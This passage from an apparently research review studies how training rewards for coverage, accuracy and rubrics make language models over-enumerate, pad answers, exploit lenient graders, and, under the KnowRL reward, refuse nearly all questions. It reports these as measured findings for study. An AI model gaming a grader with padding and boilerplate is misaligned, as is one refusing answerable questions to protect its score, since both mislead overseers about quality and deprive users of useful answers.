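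This does not show that a reward for coverage causes over-enumeration. The coverage ratings measured the finished models and were not part of the reward. The raters were judging how well a summary would serve someone who could not see the post, and another fact usually improves a summary of under 48 tokens for that reader.

### Separate scores for completeness and conciseness

Some newer methods report two numbers instead of combining them with a weight, so readers can see the tradeoff each answer makes. FineSurE (2024) uses a language model to compare a summary with a list of key facts. Completeness is the share of the key facts that the summary contains, and conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact. If answers A and B were summaries with one fact in each sentence, A would score 75% for completeness and 100% for conciseness, and B would score 100% and 25%.

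However, counting whole sentences misses unneeded facts that share a sentence with a needed one. B has 24 unneeded facts and eight needed ones. If its writer put three unneeded facts in the same sentence as each needed one, every sentence would contain a key fact and conciseness would rise to 100%, even though the reader would still have to read all 32 facts.

OpeNLGauge, the fault-marking method that Kartáč and colleagues developed, can catch unnecessary material inside a sentence because it marks stretches of text of any length. Five language models mark the faults separately, and a sixth merges their annotations. Language models tend to confuse one quality with another, so a low score for conciseness might reflect a factual error. To guard against this, the prompt limits each model to the quality in question and requires at least one marked fault for any score below the maximum.

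Separate scores also only postpone the choice of weight. Anyone who averages them to rank systems or to make a reward has to decide how much surplus content is as bad as one missing fact.

### Scoring answers by readings, facts and nuggets

Scoring answers to questions also requires a list of expected items, which test designers have drawn from several sources. ASQA, a test from 2022, uses the possible readings of an ambiguous question. "When did London host the Summer Olympics?" could refer to 1908, 1948 or 2012. A second model, using only the answer being scored, tries to answer a precise version of the question for each reading. ASQA combines the result with a ROUGE comparison against human-written answers. Many later studies instead report only recall, the share of expected short answers that appear in the text. An answer with all three years then gets full marks, and an answer with only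 2012 gets a third.

That is reasonable if the reader wants every reading, which is the assumption behind ASQA. For someone who only wants to know about the most recent Games, the other two years are unnecessary, but the score doesn't account for this. Researchers have since used ASQA questions for training as well as testing.

Scores that count facts have a different weakness. FActScore, from 2023, splits an answer into individual claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports. This is a form of precision, but it doesn't measure whether the reader needs each claim. The one-sentence egg answer and the eight-sentence version both score 100%, because everything in them is true.

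LongFact, a 2024 test that checks claims by searching the web, adds a kind of recall. It divides the number of supported facts by a target number *K* and caps the result at 1. If *K* is 64, eight supported facts give a recall of 8/64, and each additional one adds 1/64 until the answer reaches the target. Irrelevant facts don't count, but any accurate fact on the topic does. LongFact's prompts ask for long, detailed answers, so this formula may suit the test, but it would be a poor reward for questions that need only a short answer.

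More than twenty years after Voorhees's trial, *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) applied nuggets to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes an answer from documents found by a search. Its central hypothesis is that the 2003 method "provides a solid foundation" for evaluating such systems. Its main scores are forms of nugget recall, and language models can now draw up the lists and check the answers. Recall is easier to defend for these answers, and for the long reports that AI research agents compile, because people who ask for them usually want breadth. But a report with every nugget gets the same recall score even if it has twenty pages of surplus, unless the evaluation limits or penalizes the extra material in some other way.

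*MAVIS* (Song, Park and Kim, 2026) scores answers for completeness, a form of recall, and for relevance. The model gets a photograph and a question such as "what's this metal gear assembly for?", and must write an answer with citations. Completeness measures how thoroughly the answer covers a list of reference facts. Relevance measures how well each sentence of the answer addresses the question and the photograph. For each measure, the grader gives every fact or sentence 1, 0.5 or 0 and averages the results. An answer with two fully relevant sentences, one partly relevant sentence and one irrelevant sentence scores 0.625 for relevance. Song and colleagues added the relevance measure because a model could otherwise reach high completeness by generating excessive or irrelevant information.

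The reference facts came from long Reddit comments, and human annotators judged 85.7% of them relevant to the question. Without this check, the completeness score would have rewarded models for repeating the irrelevant facts, about one in seven. People over-enumerate too, so a list of expected items taken from their answers can encourage models to do the same.

A sentence can be relevant to the question without being needed. The visitor who asked how to get from the station to the museum has no use for a sentence about the other tram lines, but a grader could correctly give it 0.5 on this scale because it is at least partly relevant.

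### Separating length from information

Scores that compare whole answers don't use a list of items, so length bias is again a concern. In AlpacaEval, a widely used test of this kind, a language model judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model, and the score is the share of comparisons the model wins. A length-controlled version fits a statistical model to the judge's choices and removes the part that depends on length, which makes it harder to win by writing more. But the correction doesn't help distinguish an answer that develops one point from an answer of the same length that lists ten.

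Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, studied why LLM judges choose longer answers. They divided the quality a judge perceives in an answer into two parts, desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimated with conditional entropy, roughly a measure of how unpredictable the text is given the question. Adding a new fact increases information mass, while repeating a sentence barely changes it.

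GPT-4 wrote the answers and also judged them against its own ordinary answers, so a 50% win rate was neutral. One experiment was designed to change desirability while holding information mass steady. Pasting the same answer three times lowered the win rate below 50%, even though it tripled the length. Biased, illogical and toxic answers also lost, as did answers full of broad, unrelated details. Answers written to be logical or relevant won more than half the time.

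In another experiment, Hu and colleagues varied the amount of information by asking for concise or detailed answers. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects the judge mainly because longer answers contain more information.

The tripled answers are good evidence against the simplest form of length bias, in which any extra words raise the score. They are not decisive, because the judge may have penalized the obvious repetition more than it rewarded the length. The comparison of detailed and concise answers isn't decisive on its own either, because the detailed answers were both longer and more informative.

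The judge marked down unrelated details but favoured comprehensive treatment of related ones. This is the most important finding for over-enumeration, because the surplus items are on topic and so resemble the details the judge favoured. None of the experiments tested this directly by adding accurate, related facts that the user did not need. Conditional entropy could not have identified such facts, because it does not measure whether anyone needs the information.

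To raise both parts at once, Hu and colleagues then prompted the model to give a "richly detailed" response, keep each part of it relevant and logical, and cover all relevant aspects thoroughly. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4's win rate rose from 50% to 70.2%. The table gives averages over AlpacaEval and five other instruction sets.

| Model | Win rate with ordinary prompt | Win rate with the added prompt |
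|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 13.9% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4 | 50.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.8% | 59.7% |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 32.7% | 52.3% |

None of these models had further training, so they could already write answers that the judge preferred. The gains do not show that users were better off. In one example, the task was to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of around 600 words, while people chose a much shorter one.

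As a remedy, Hu and colleagues proposed comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. They used this method to examine TÜLU 2 models trained with and without direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. At all three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion parameters, preference training raised the win rate, but by more on ordinary AlpacaEval than in the length-matched comparison, so some of the apparent gain came from length. The rest could come from better answers or from more items in the same space. The win rate isn't enough to determine which, or to identify the feature of the preference data that changed the models. To identify that feature, researchers need to train the same starting model with different rewards and compare the resulting answers.

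## Training experiments with separate rewards for completeness, accuracy and relevance

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained T5-large, a language model with under a billion parameters, with three rewards, for relevance, accuracy and completeness, then repeated the training with each reward left out in turn. Although developers have since moved on to much larger models, the experiment is still one of the cleanest tests of what happens when a developer rewards completeness and accuracy but not relevance.

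The model answered ambiguous questions from ASQA, using Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. Wu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 human-written answers. Workers then marked the faults in its answers to other questions, and the researchers used these marks to train three reward models.

| Reward | Text it scores | Faults it looks for | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Each clause, cut at commas and semicolons | Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | 0.3 |
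| Accuracy | Each sentence | Claims that the passages contradict or do not support | 0.5 |
| Completeness | The whole answer | Missing information | 0.3 |

The relevance and accuracy models give +1 to text without a fault and −1 to text with one. The completeness model gives the whole answer a single number, which it learned from pairs of answers where one left out less than the other. If *r* stands for the clause scores, *a* for the sentence scores and *c* for completeness, the reward is

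$$R = 0.3\,(r_1 + r_2 + \dots) + 0.5\,(a_1 + a_2 + \dots) + 0.3\,c$$

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Under this formula, an accurate sentence with one relevant clause earns 0.8, before any effect on completeness. If the clause is irrelevant, the sentence still earns 0.2, because the 0.5 for accuracy outweighs the 0.3 penalty. A second irrelevant clause lowers the total to −0.1. Without the relevance reward, every accurate sentence earns 0.5 whether or not it helps answer the question.

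### Removing the relevance reward

The table gives results on 500 development questions. The relevance and accuracy columns show the share of clauses or sentences in which the corresponding reward model detected no fault. The completeness column shows the completeness reward model's average output, which has no natural scale.

| Rewards in training | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness | Length in tokens |
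|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.514 | 0.735 | 0.065 | 96.7 |
| All three | 0.516 | 0.825 | 0.266 | 101.8 |
| All but relevance | 0.249 | 0.771 | 0.742 | 179.3 |
| All but accuracy | 0.716 | 0.640 | −0.177 | 78.1 |
| All but completeness | 0.565 | 0.799 | 0.123 | 93.9 |

Without the relevance reward, answers grew by three quarters and the share of clauses free of relevance errors halved. Wu and colleagues found that the model was copying large amounts of text from the passages. Answers were limited to 200 tokens and might otherwise have grown longer.

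One question was how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, a cruise ship that ran aground in 2012. The model trained with all three rewards described the ship and the accident in two sentences, then gave the total cost of the disaster, about $2 billion. Without the relevance reward, the model added the date the salvage began and the hour the ship came upright, described the refloating, towing and scrapping, and then gave the cost twice. Without the accuracy reward, it answered in one sentence but attributed the whole $2 billion to raising the ship, although that figure also covers compensation to victims.

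The completeness and accuracy rewards both favour adding material, since the accuracy reward gives 0.5 for each true sentence. Removing the accuracy reward shortened answers to 78 tokens, while removing the completeness reward shortened them only to 94. The experiment shows that rewards for content lengthen answers when nothing penalizes irrelevance. It does not show how much each reward contributed, because no run used the completeness reward alone.

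*RSAT* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that answered questions about tables and cited the cells behind each step of their reasoning. When the researchers removed a reward for parsimony, the models cited five or six cells per step instead of one or two.

### Changing the weight on relevance

Wu and colleagues also kept all three rewards and changed only the weight on relevance. This gave three settings, which they named after the length of the answers.

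| Setting | Weight on relevance | Length in tokens | Relevance | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.4 | 74.9 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 98.7 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 |
| Long | 0.2 | 109.6 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 |

Every measure moved steadily in one direction, so the earlier result is less likely to have been a quirk of a single training run. Accuracy improved as relevance got worse, probably because copied background is nearly always true and a direct answer is easier to get wrong. A developer who increases the weight on relevance may therefore get answers that are more focused but contain more mistakes.

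For comparison, the researchers trained the same starting model the usual way, on workers' choices between whole answers. Human evaluators found that the trained model's answers had far fewer factual errors than the starting model's, but more irrelevance, repetition and incoherence. The preference reward model agreed with the workers' choices only 57% of the time, while the completeness reward model picked the more complete answer of a pair 71% of the time.

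### Which background counts as relevant

The relevance model agreed with the workers on 69.6% of clauses, while two workers agreed with each other on 83%. It had particular trouble with background information, which is the kind of material that over-enumeration adds. Wu and colleagues examined 20 of its mistakes, and all 20 involved background. The model either flagged background that workers had accepted or passed closely related background that they had marked irrelevant.

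The workers also followed a generous standard that counted background as crucial if it appeared in the human-written ASQA answer. Those answers are meant to explain every reading of an ambiguous question. When asked when the Rams, an American football team, went to St. Louis, ChatGPT answered in one sentence with the year and the period they played there. The model trained with all three rewards wrote five sentences, which also covered the team's founding in 1936 and its other moves. Wu and colleagues thought ChatGPT's answers generally lacked background needed to clarify ambiguous questions. But a reader who just wants the date doesn't need the team's history, so training with a relevance reward can still produce over-enumeration if the people who define relevance expect a lot of background.

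### Rewarding true facts

More recent experiments start from a different problem, which is how to stop models from stating falsehoods in long answers. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, to reason before answering factual questions. During training, software checked each answer's claims against web search results. If *T* is the number of claims and *F* the number that the search results support, the reward is

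$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,w$$

where *w* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. Answers in the wrong format get −1.

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It discourages false claims, but a model can score well on it by saying very little, since one correct fact is much easier to produce than fifty.

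The second term rewards detail to prevent this. Because it is logarithmic, each additional fact adds less than the one before. With *λ* at 0.1, going from 10 true facts to 20 adds about 0.065, and going from 40 to 50 adds about 0.022. But any additional true fact still increases the term.

In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on precision and detail even though most of it was not about Wildes. The third reward, for relevance, compares the whole answer with an ordinary one, which should catch answers that stray from the question.

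The experiments tested combinations of the rewards for completeness, accuracy and relevance on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the starting model, so a win rate of 50% means no change in overall quality.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | True claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
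| Precision and detail (*λ* = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and comparison | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (*λ* = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not make answers less detailed here. The formula may explain part of this, since the added 1 gives longer answers a small advantage. An answer whose only claim is true scores 0.5, while an answer with nine claims, all true, scores 0.9.

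Adding the detail bonus without the comparison raised the number of true claims by more than a quarter and lowered the win rate by almost seven points. Chen and colleagues found that the answers contained more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. This is close to over-enumeration. Length bias in the judge can't easily explain the result, because the answers with more true claims lost more often.

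The comparison term raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4% but barely changed the number of true claims. It seems to have changed which facts the model included, or how it presented them, without making the answers sparser. The win rate measures overall quality, so it does not show how much of the gain came from relevance. Some gain was also to be expected because the reward included the same kind of comparison, although a different model judged the answers in training. No people checked the results. For their main model, the researchers set *λ* to zero and dropped the detail bonus.

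### A reproduction with and without the relevance term

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for making models more accurate, including this one. Their first run left out the comparison term, so they repeated the run with the full reward, which gave them a controlled test of that term. They counted the true claims in each answer, then used a language model to remove those irrelevant to the prompt. Alpaca-Fact is a set of general instructions that ask for facts.

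| Test and reward | True claims | True and relevant claims | True but irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, without comparison | 10.5 | 9.4 | 1.1 |
| Biographies, with comparison | 10.1 | 9.1 | 1.0 |
| Alpaca-Fact, without comparison | 18.2 | 13.4 | 4.8 |
| Alpaca-Fact, with comparison | 17.7 | 13.3 | 4.4 |

The relevance term made no measurable difference, possibly because it was too small. It can add at most 0.1, and the model won only about a third of the comparisons, so on average it added about 0.03 to a reward of roughly 0.3. In the run without the term, when asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him and described what garden designers do. That answer scored 0.93 for precision. An answer about Suarez with half its claims supported would score about 0.5, and winning the comparison would raise it only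 to about 0.6.

This is weak evidence against the original result, though. Amatya and colleagues trained for only 400 steps, 11% of the original amount, and updated only a small set of added weights. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, about a tenth of the published gains. With so little change in the model, the effect of one small term would have been hard to detect.

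The same limit applies to the finding that the reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims. The untrained model already included 1.4 such claims per biography, so this short training did not increase the number. The relevance filter was also too strict. Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and confirmed only 55% of the claims it had marked irrelevant.

### Accuracy rewards and very short answers

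Rewards for accuracy can also make models decline to answer too often. KnowRL, one of the five methods, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *p* of being right, answering earns 3*p* − 1 on average. Declining earns more whenever *p* is below two thirds, as it nearly always is on hard questions.

In four of Amatya and colleagues' five KnowRL runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of questions. The fifth run used a lower learning rate after an initial stage of supervised training, and its refusal rate stayed at 0.2%. The reward favoured refusal in all five runs, so the incentive alone did not determine the outcome. The version that KnowRL's developers released declined 93% of a set of 500 questions and got two right, while the model it was built from declined 10% and got nine right. Reported accuracy still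 rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, because the measure leaves out refusals.

Training can also shorten long answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave an answer 1 point if every claim in it had support and 0 otherwise. On questions about a supplied document, the average number of claims per answer fell from 14.2 to 6.2 for one model and from 8.5 to 4.5 for another. The second model also learned to refuse about 30% of requests for biographies.

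The researchers had tried to prevent this with a penalty for low information density. It takes 0.2 points from an answer that is sufficient but has no extra details, 0.1 from one with some additional relevant information, and nothing from one that is "rich and comprehensive". The one-sentence egg answer therefore loses 0.2 points, while the eight-sentence version loses none. This directly rewards over-enumeration, but answers still became shorter because a single unsupported claim takes away a full point.

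*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a similar all-or-nothing reward but doesn't directly reward extra detail. It relies instead on a penalty for drifting from the starting model to preserve that model's correct answers.

### Restoring content with coverage

A few months later, the same group compared the all-or-nothing reward with a reward for covering a list of points written for each question (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *From Refuse to Richness*). Two language models each drafted a version of the list, and a third merged the drafts. The third model was told to keep every distinct concept and to mark a point as required if either draft did. An answer that covers all the required points earns 0.8, and optional points can then add up to 0.2 more.

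All the models trained on the same 4,000 prompts, and only the reward varied. The table shows average results for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on four tests. Support is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences.

| Reward | Support | Coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 |
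| Coverage only | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Half support, half coverage | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| Support, coverage and comparison | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 |

An all-or-nothing reward favours short answers because each added sentence is another chance to lose the reward. If each sentence independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a 16-sentence answer has a 44% chance of containing no unsupported sentence, and a 36-sentence answer has a 16% chance. In early runs with a second model, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the support-only reward made answers much shorter within a few steps. Wang and colleagues had to add a penalty for very short answers before the experiment could continue.

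The averages for Qwen overstate the loss of coverage. On biographies written from memory, coverage fell from about 0.39 to below 0.05 for every trained version, even the one rewarded only for coverage, so rewarding support can't have caused that drop. Across the other three tests, the support-only reward lowered coverage from 0.48 to 0.43, and the coverage-only reward raised it to 0.71. The DeepSeek results are clearer, because the support-only reward lowered coverage on all four tests and cut the number of factual sentences per answer from 19 to about nine.

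Adding coverage to the reward restored the missing content in both models. Training on coverage alone also helped Qwen with creative writing, where a language model judge preferred its answers to a fixed competitor's 38% of the time, compared with 21% for the starting model and 11% for the support-only version. Rewarding coverage can therefore be useful, especially when the alternative is a model that has learned to say as little as possible.

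But the coverage-only answers probably included many facts the reader didn't need. They averaged 36 factual sentences, more than twice as many as the starting model's answers, while the lists had at most 25 points. Some points take several sentences to cover and some of the sentences were false, so this gap doesn't show how many facts were unneeded, and Wang and colleagues did not measure that. Their most balanced reward produced answers with 50% more factual sentences than the starting model's. They treat this increase as an improvement, but it might not be one for a narrow question.

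### What changing one reward establishes

When the starting model, prompts and training method stay the same, a large difference between two trained models is good evidence that the reward caused it. These experiments show that rewards for content can make answers longer and less relevant, and that rewards for accuracy alone can make them too short. They also suggest that the form of a relevance reward matters. Wu and colleagues' clause-by-clause penalty kept answers much shorter. Chen and colleagues' comparison of whole answers left the number of true claims almost unchanged, and adding such a comparison in the Qwen experiments slightly increased the number of factual sentences. A judge comparing whole answers can easily prefer the one with more background.

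The trained models in these comparisons had at most eight billion parameters. Larger models may be better at selecting the facts a reader needs, or at finding extra facts that a grader will accept. Most of the prompts were requests for biographies, explanations and other long answers, where readers want some breadth.

Another weakness is how the studies measured their results. The experiment that removed one reward at a time used the same reward models for training and for most of the scores. Some fall in the relevance score was therefore expected when the relevance reward was removed, although the change in length does not depend on those models. The later studies relied mainly on language models to judge relevance, coverage and quality. None of these studies asked the people with the questions which facts they had needed.

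## Training experiments with rubrics: higher scores, worse answers

The rewards in the earlier experiments had two or three terms, but a rubric can reward dozens of items in one answer. Rubric rewards spread quickly from 2025 because they raised scores on questions whose answers software cannot check. In 2026, several groups found that the same training could make a model's answers worse than they were before training, according to judges who worked without a rubric.

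### What rubric rewards achieved

Gunjal and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. For each prompt, a stronger model turned a reference answer into a rubric. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. Its rubric has 22 points for things to include, of which five are for the recommended dose and 17 are for the formula, the calculation, the patient's data and explanations. A clinician may well want some of that extra material, but the rubric rewards all of it whether or not the clinician wants it.

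The best version gave the grader the whole rubric and asked for a single score from 1 to 10, instead of adding up points. It also improved accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, by up to 7% relative to training on a grader's overall rating. Listing extra items doesn't help on a multiple-choice test, so over-enumeration can't explain that gain.

*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) expanded the method to about 110,000 prompts. Several language models drafted criteria for each prompt, and another step merged the drafts. A model then compared two excellent answers and added criteria to distinguish exceptional answers from excellent ones. This step can only lengthen the list. Medical and writing prompts ended up with more than 30 criteria on average.

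A 14-billion-parameter model trained with these rubrics scored 69.3 on HealthBench, slightly above GPT-5's 67.2. It also scored 74.4 on Arena-Hard, which uses general prompts and compares whole answers, while the standard chat version of the same model scored 21.0. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rubrics written to distinguish among very good answers substantially reduce the harm from optimizing a reward too hard.

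Both groups also tested whether penalties helped. Gunjal and colleagues got 37.2% on a HealthBench subset with or without criteria for common pitfalls, and 34.9% when they kept just the essential criteria. Li and colleagues got 66.2 with positive criteria alone and 63.2 with penalties added. They attributed the lower score to the grader's poor accuracy in judging negative criteria, and dropped the penalties.

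These results gave developers a reason to write long lists of things to include. But HealthBench's own rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, so its scores are a poor guide to whether penalties would have kept answers focused.

### Grader errors and the exploitation rate

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) comes from Scale AI, which also produced *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the two papers share three authors. Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to distinguish grader errors, where the grader marks a criterion as met when it isn't, from rubric gaps, where the grader applies the rubric correctly but still rewards a bad answer because the rubric left something out.

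They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub. Each subject had two main runs that differed only in the grader. They checked the results with a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that took no part in training. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both.

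Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training grader had newly accepted on 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected. If the grader newly accepts criteria worth 100 points and all three judges reject criteria worth 39 of those points, the rate is 39%.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|
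| Medicine, weak grader | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong grader | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the weak-grader medical run, about two thirds of the newly awarded credit was undeserved. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in undeserved credit under the weak grader.

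The grader errors fell into three groups. In 36% of them, the grader accepted part of a compound requirement, such as two symptoms when the criterion required three. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for advice without the reason that the criterion also required. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic in place of the specific claim. This last kind of error can encourage listing, because a bare mention gets the same credit as a proper explanation.

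### An accurate grader still rewarded worse answers

The strong grader made far fewer errors, so the medical run that used it is the better test of the rubrics themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model's answers to 500 prompts before and after training. When the panel judges had the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On 304 of the 432 prompts that remained after excluding ties, the judges preferred the trained model when they had the rubric and the starting model when they didn't.

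The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows the average ratings for the medical test prompts and the changes on HealthBench, which was not used in training.

| Quality | Starting model, medical prompts | Change after training, medical prompts | Change after training, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
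| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the medical prompts, only completeness improved, and it is the quality closest to coverage. Conciseness fell most, but that rating combines padding, repetition and surplus items. Relevance, a closer measure of over-enumeration, fell to 4.82, where a 4 means mostly on topic "with some drift or padding". So the added material was mostly related to the question, as one would expect from over-enumeration.

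Overall ratings fell less with a stronger grader, but they still fell. On the smaller set of prompts used to compare all the runs, the rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak grader and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong-grader science run came closest to parity, but the trained model still won only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

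The effect was also weaker on HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, in which presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of the weight and absence-based criteria 22.5%. That balance could explain why judges who saw the rubrics favoured the trained model less often. It can't explain why ratings fell less among judges who did not see the rubrics, because the model wasn't trained on them either. The smaller fall is more likely due to the difference in prompts, since answers grew by about two thirds on HealthBench and nearly tripled in length on the medical test prompts.

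### What the rubrics rewarded

The table divides the presence-based criteria (90.2% of the weight in RubricHub's medical rubrics) and the absence-based criteria (8.6%) into smaller groups. It also shows how often the model met each kind before and after training with the strong grader.

| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
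| Lists several items, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Makes no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something specified | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

Overall, the model went from meeting 27.6% of presence-based criteria to meeting 42.5%, while absence-based criteria slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%.

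The differences between rows fit the theory that training raises scores most on easy criteria. Scores for disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which require no knowledge of the particular case, rose by 35 percentage points, while scores for specific facts rose by only 13. Disclaimers carried only a twelfth of the weight but supplied about a fifth of the total gain in score (calculated by multiplying each rise by its share of the weight). Specific facts supplied nearly half, so the model did not raise its score through boilerplate alone.

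The 90.2% figure somewhat overstates the reward for adding content. It includes style criteria, such as using lay language, which an answer can meet without adding anything. Without them, criteria that require a fact, a list, a topic or a disclaimer carry 79% of the weight. A language model sorted the criteria, so the exact shares are uncertain, but a moderate number of mistakes would not reverse such a large imbalance.

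The starting model's medical answers scored 0.25 out of 1 with the panel, but 0.75 when the researchers put the rubric in its instructions. In the weak-grader run, the trained model never scored above 0.38 without seeing the rubric. Part of the difference is trivial, because many criteria state the fact that the answer should contain. But the difference also suggests that much of the difficulty lay in guessing which items the rubric would reward, and a longer list is more likely to include them.

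### More claims and more errors

In the strong-grader medical run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked how answers to the same prompt changed across eight stages of training. Meeting presence-based criteria correlated with length (0.53) and with the number of factual claims (0.44), while meeting absence-based criteria had a correlation of about zero with both.

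These correlations are weaker evidence than they may seem. Length and presence-based scores both rose during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Absence-based scores barely changed, which leaves little variation for length to correlate with.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which studied grading outside training, found that longer answers to the same question got higher rubric scores, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.74 for six graders. But writers whose answers averaged about 520 characters scored no higher overall (0.868) than writers who averaged about 230 (0.875). The graders seem to have rewarded answers for covering criteria, not for length. If the same is true of graders used in training, the extra length is a by-product of adding items.

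Answers with more claims also had more errors. Meeting presence-based criteria correlated with the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but barely with the share of claims that were incorrect. That pattern would arise if each added claim were about as likely to be false as the others.

Some of the fall in factual correctness may come from how the judges counted errors. Their instructions tied the rating to the number of errors, with one or two minor errors earning a 5 and three or four errors earning a 3. An answer with two errors in 20 claims would therefore rate higher than one with four errors in 40, although both are 90% correct. The reader of the longer answer still meets twice as many false statements, but that harm is separate from over-enumeration.

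### Replications in late 2026

*Eat Your Precision* (October 2026), from researchers at KAIST and Carnegie Mellon University, repeated much of the experiment with a different training grader. It kept the same starting model, medical prompts and instructions for the rubric-free judge. Its standard coverage reward produced a larger reversal in medicine.

| Measure | Medicine, before | Medicine, after | Science, before | Science, after |
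|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric criteria covered | 22.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% | 31.4% |
| Sentences both necessary and correct | 46.6% | 25.5% | 41.8% | 33.5% |
| Length in characters | 2,432 | 9,195 | 2,673 | 4,453 |
| Wins against the starting model | n/a | 3.1% | n/a | 38.6% |

The medical model's rate of meeting presence-based criteria rose by 15.0 points, and its rate for absence-based criteria fell by 3.2. These changes were almost the same as in the original study.

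Useful material in the medical answers about doubled, from 1,100 to 2,300 characters, while everything else grew about fivefold, from 1,300 to 6,900. These are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying length by the share of sentences judged necessary and correct. The judge had the rubric when deciding what was necessary, though, so a sentence could count as necessary even if the person asking had no use for it.

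One of the published answers shows that not all of this growth was over-enumeration. Someone asks whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The trained model answers yes, suggests several medicines, adds advice on air conditioning and dehumidifiers, and signs off with "Stay well!" It then starts again under a new heading, and later does so twice more. The same three antihistamines, cetirizine, loratadine and fexofenadine, appear four times. The first mention of dehumidifiers is arguably over-enumeration, but most of what follows is repetition.

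*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026) tested newer models with four and eight billion parameters. It trained each model three times from different random starting points, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues had the resources for only one run per setting. Two judges compared the smaller model's answers from before and after training without using a rubric. The table shows how often each judge preferred the answers from before training.

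| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
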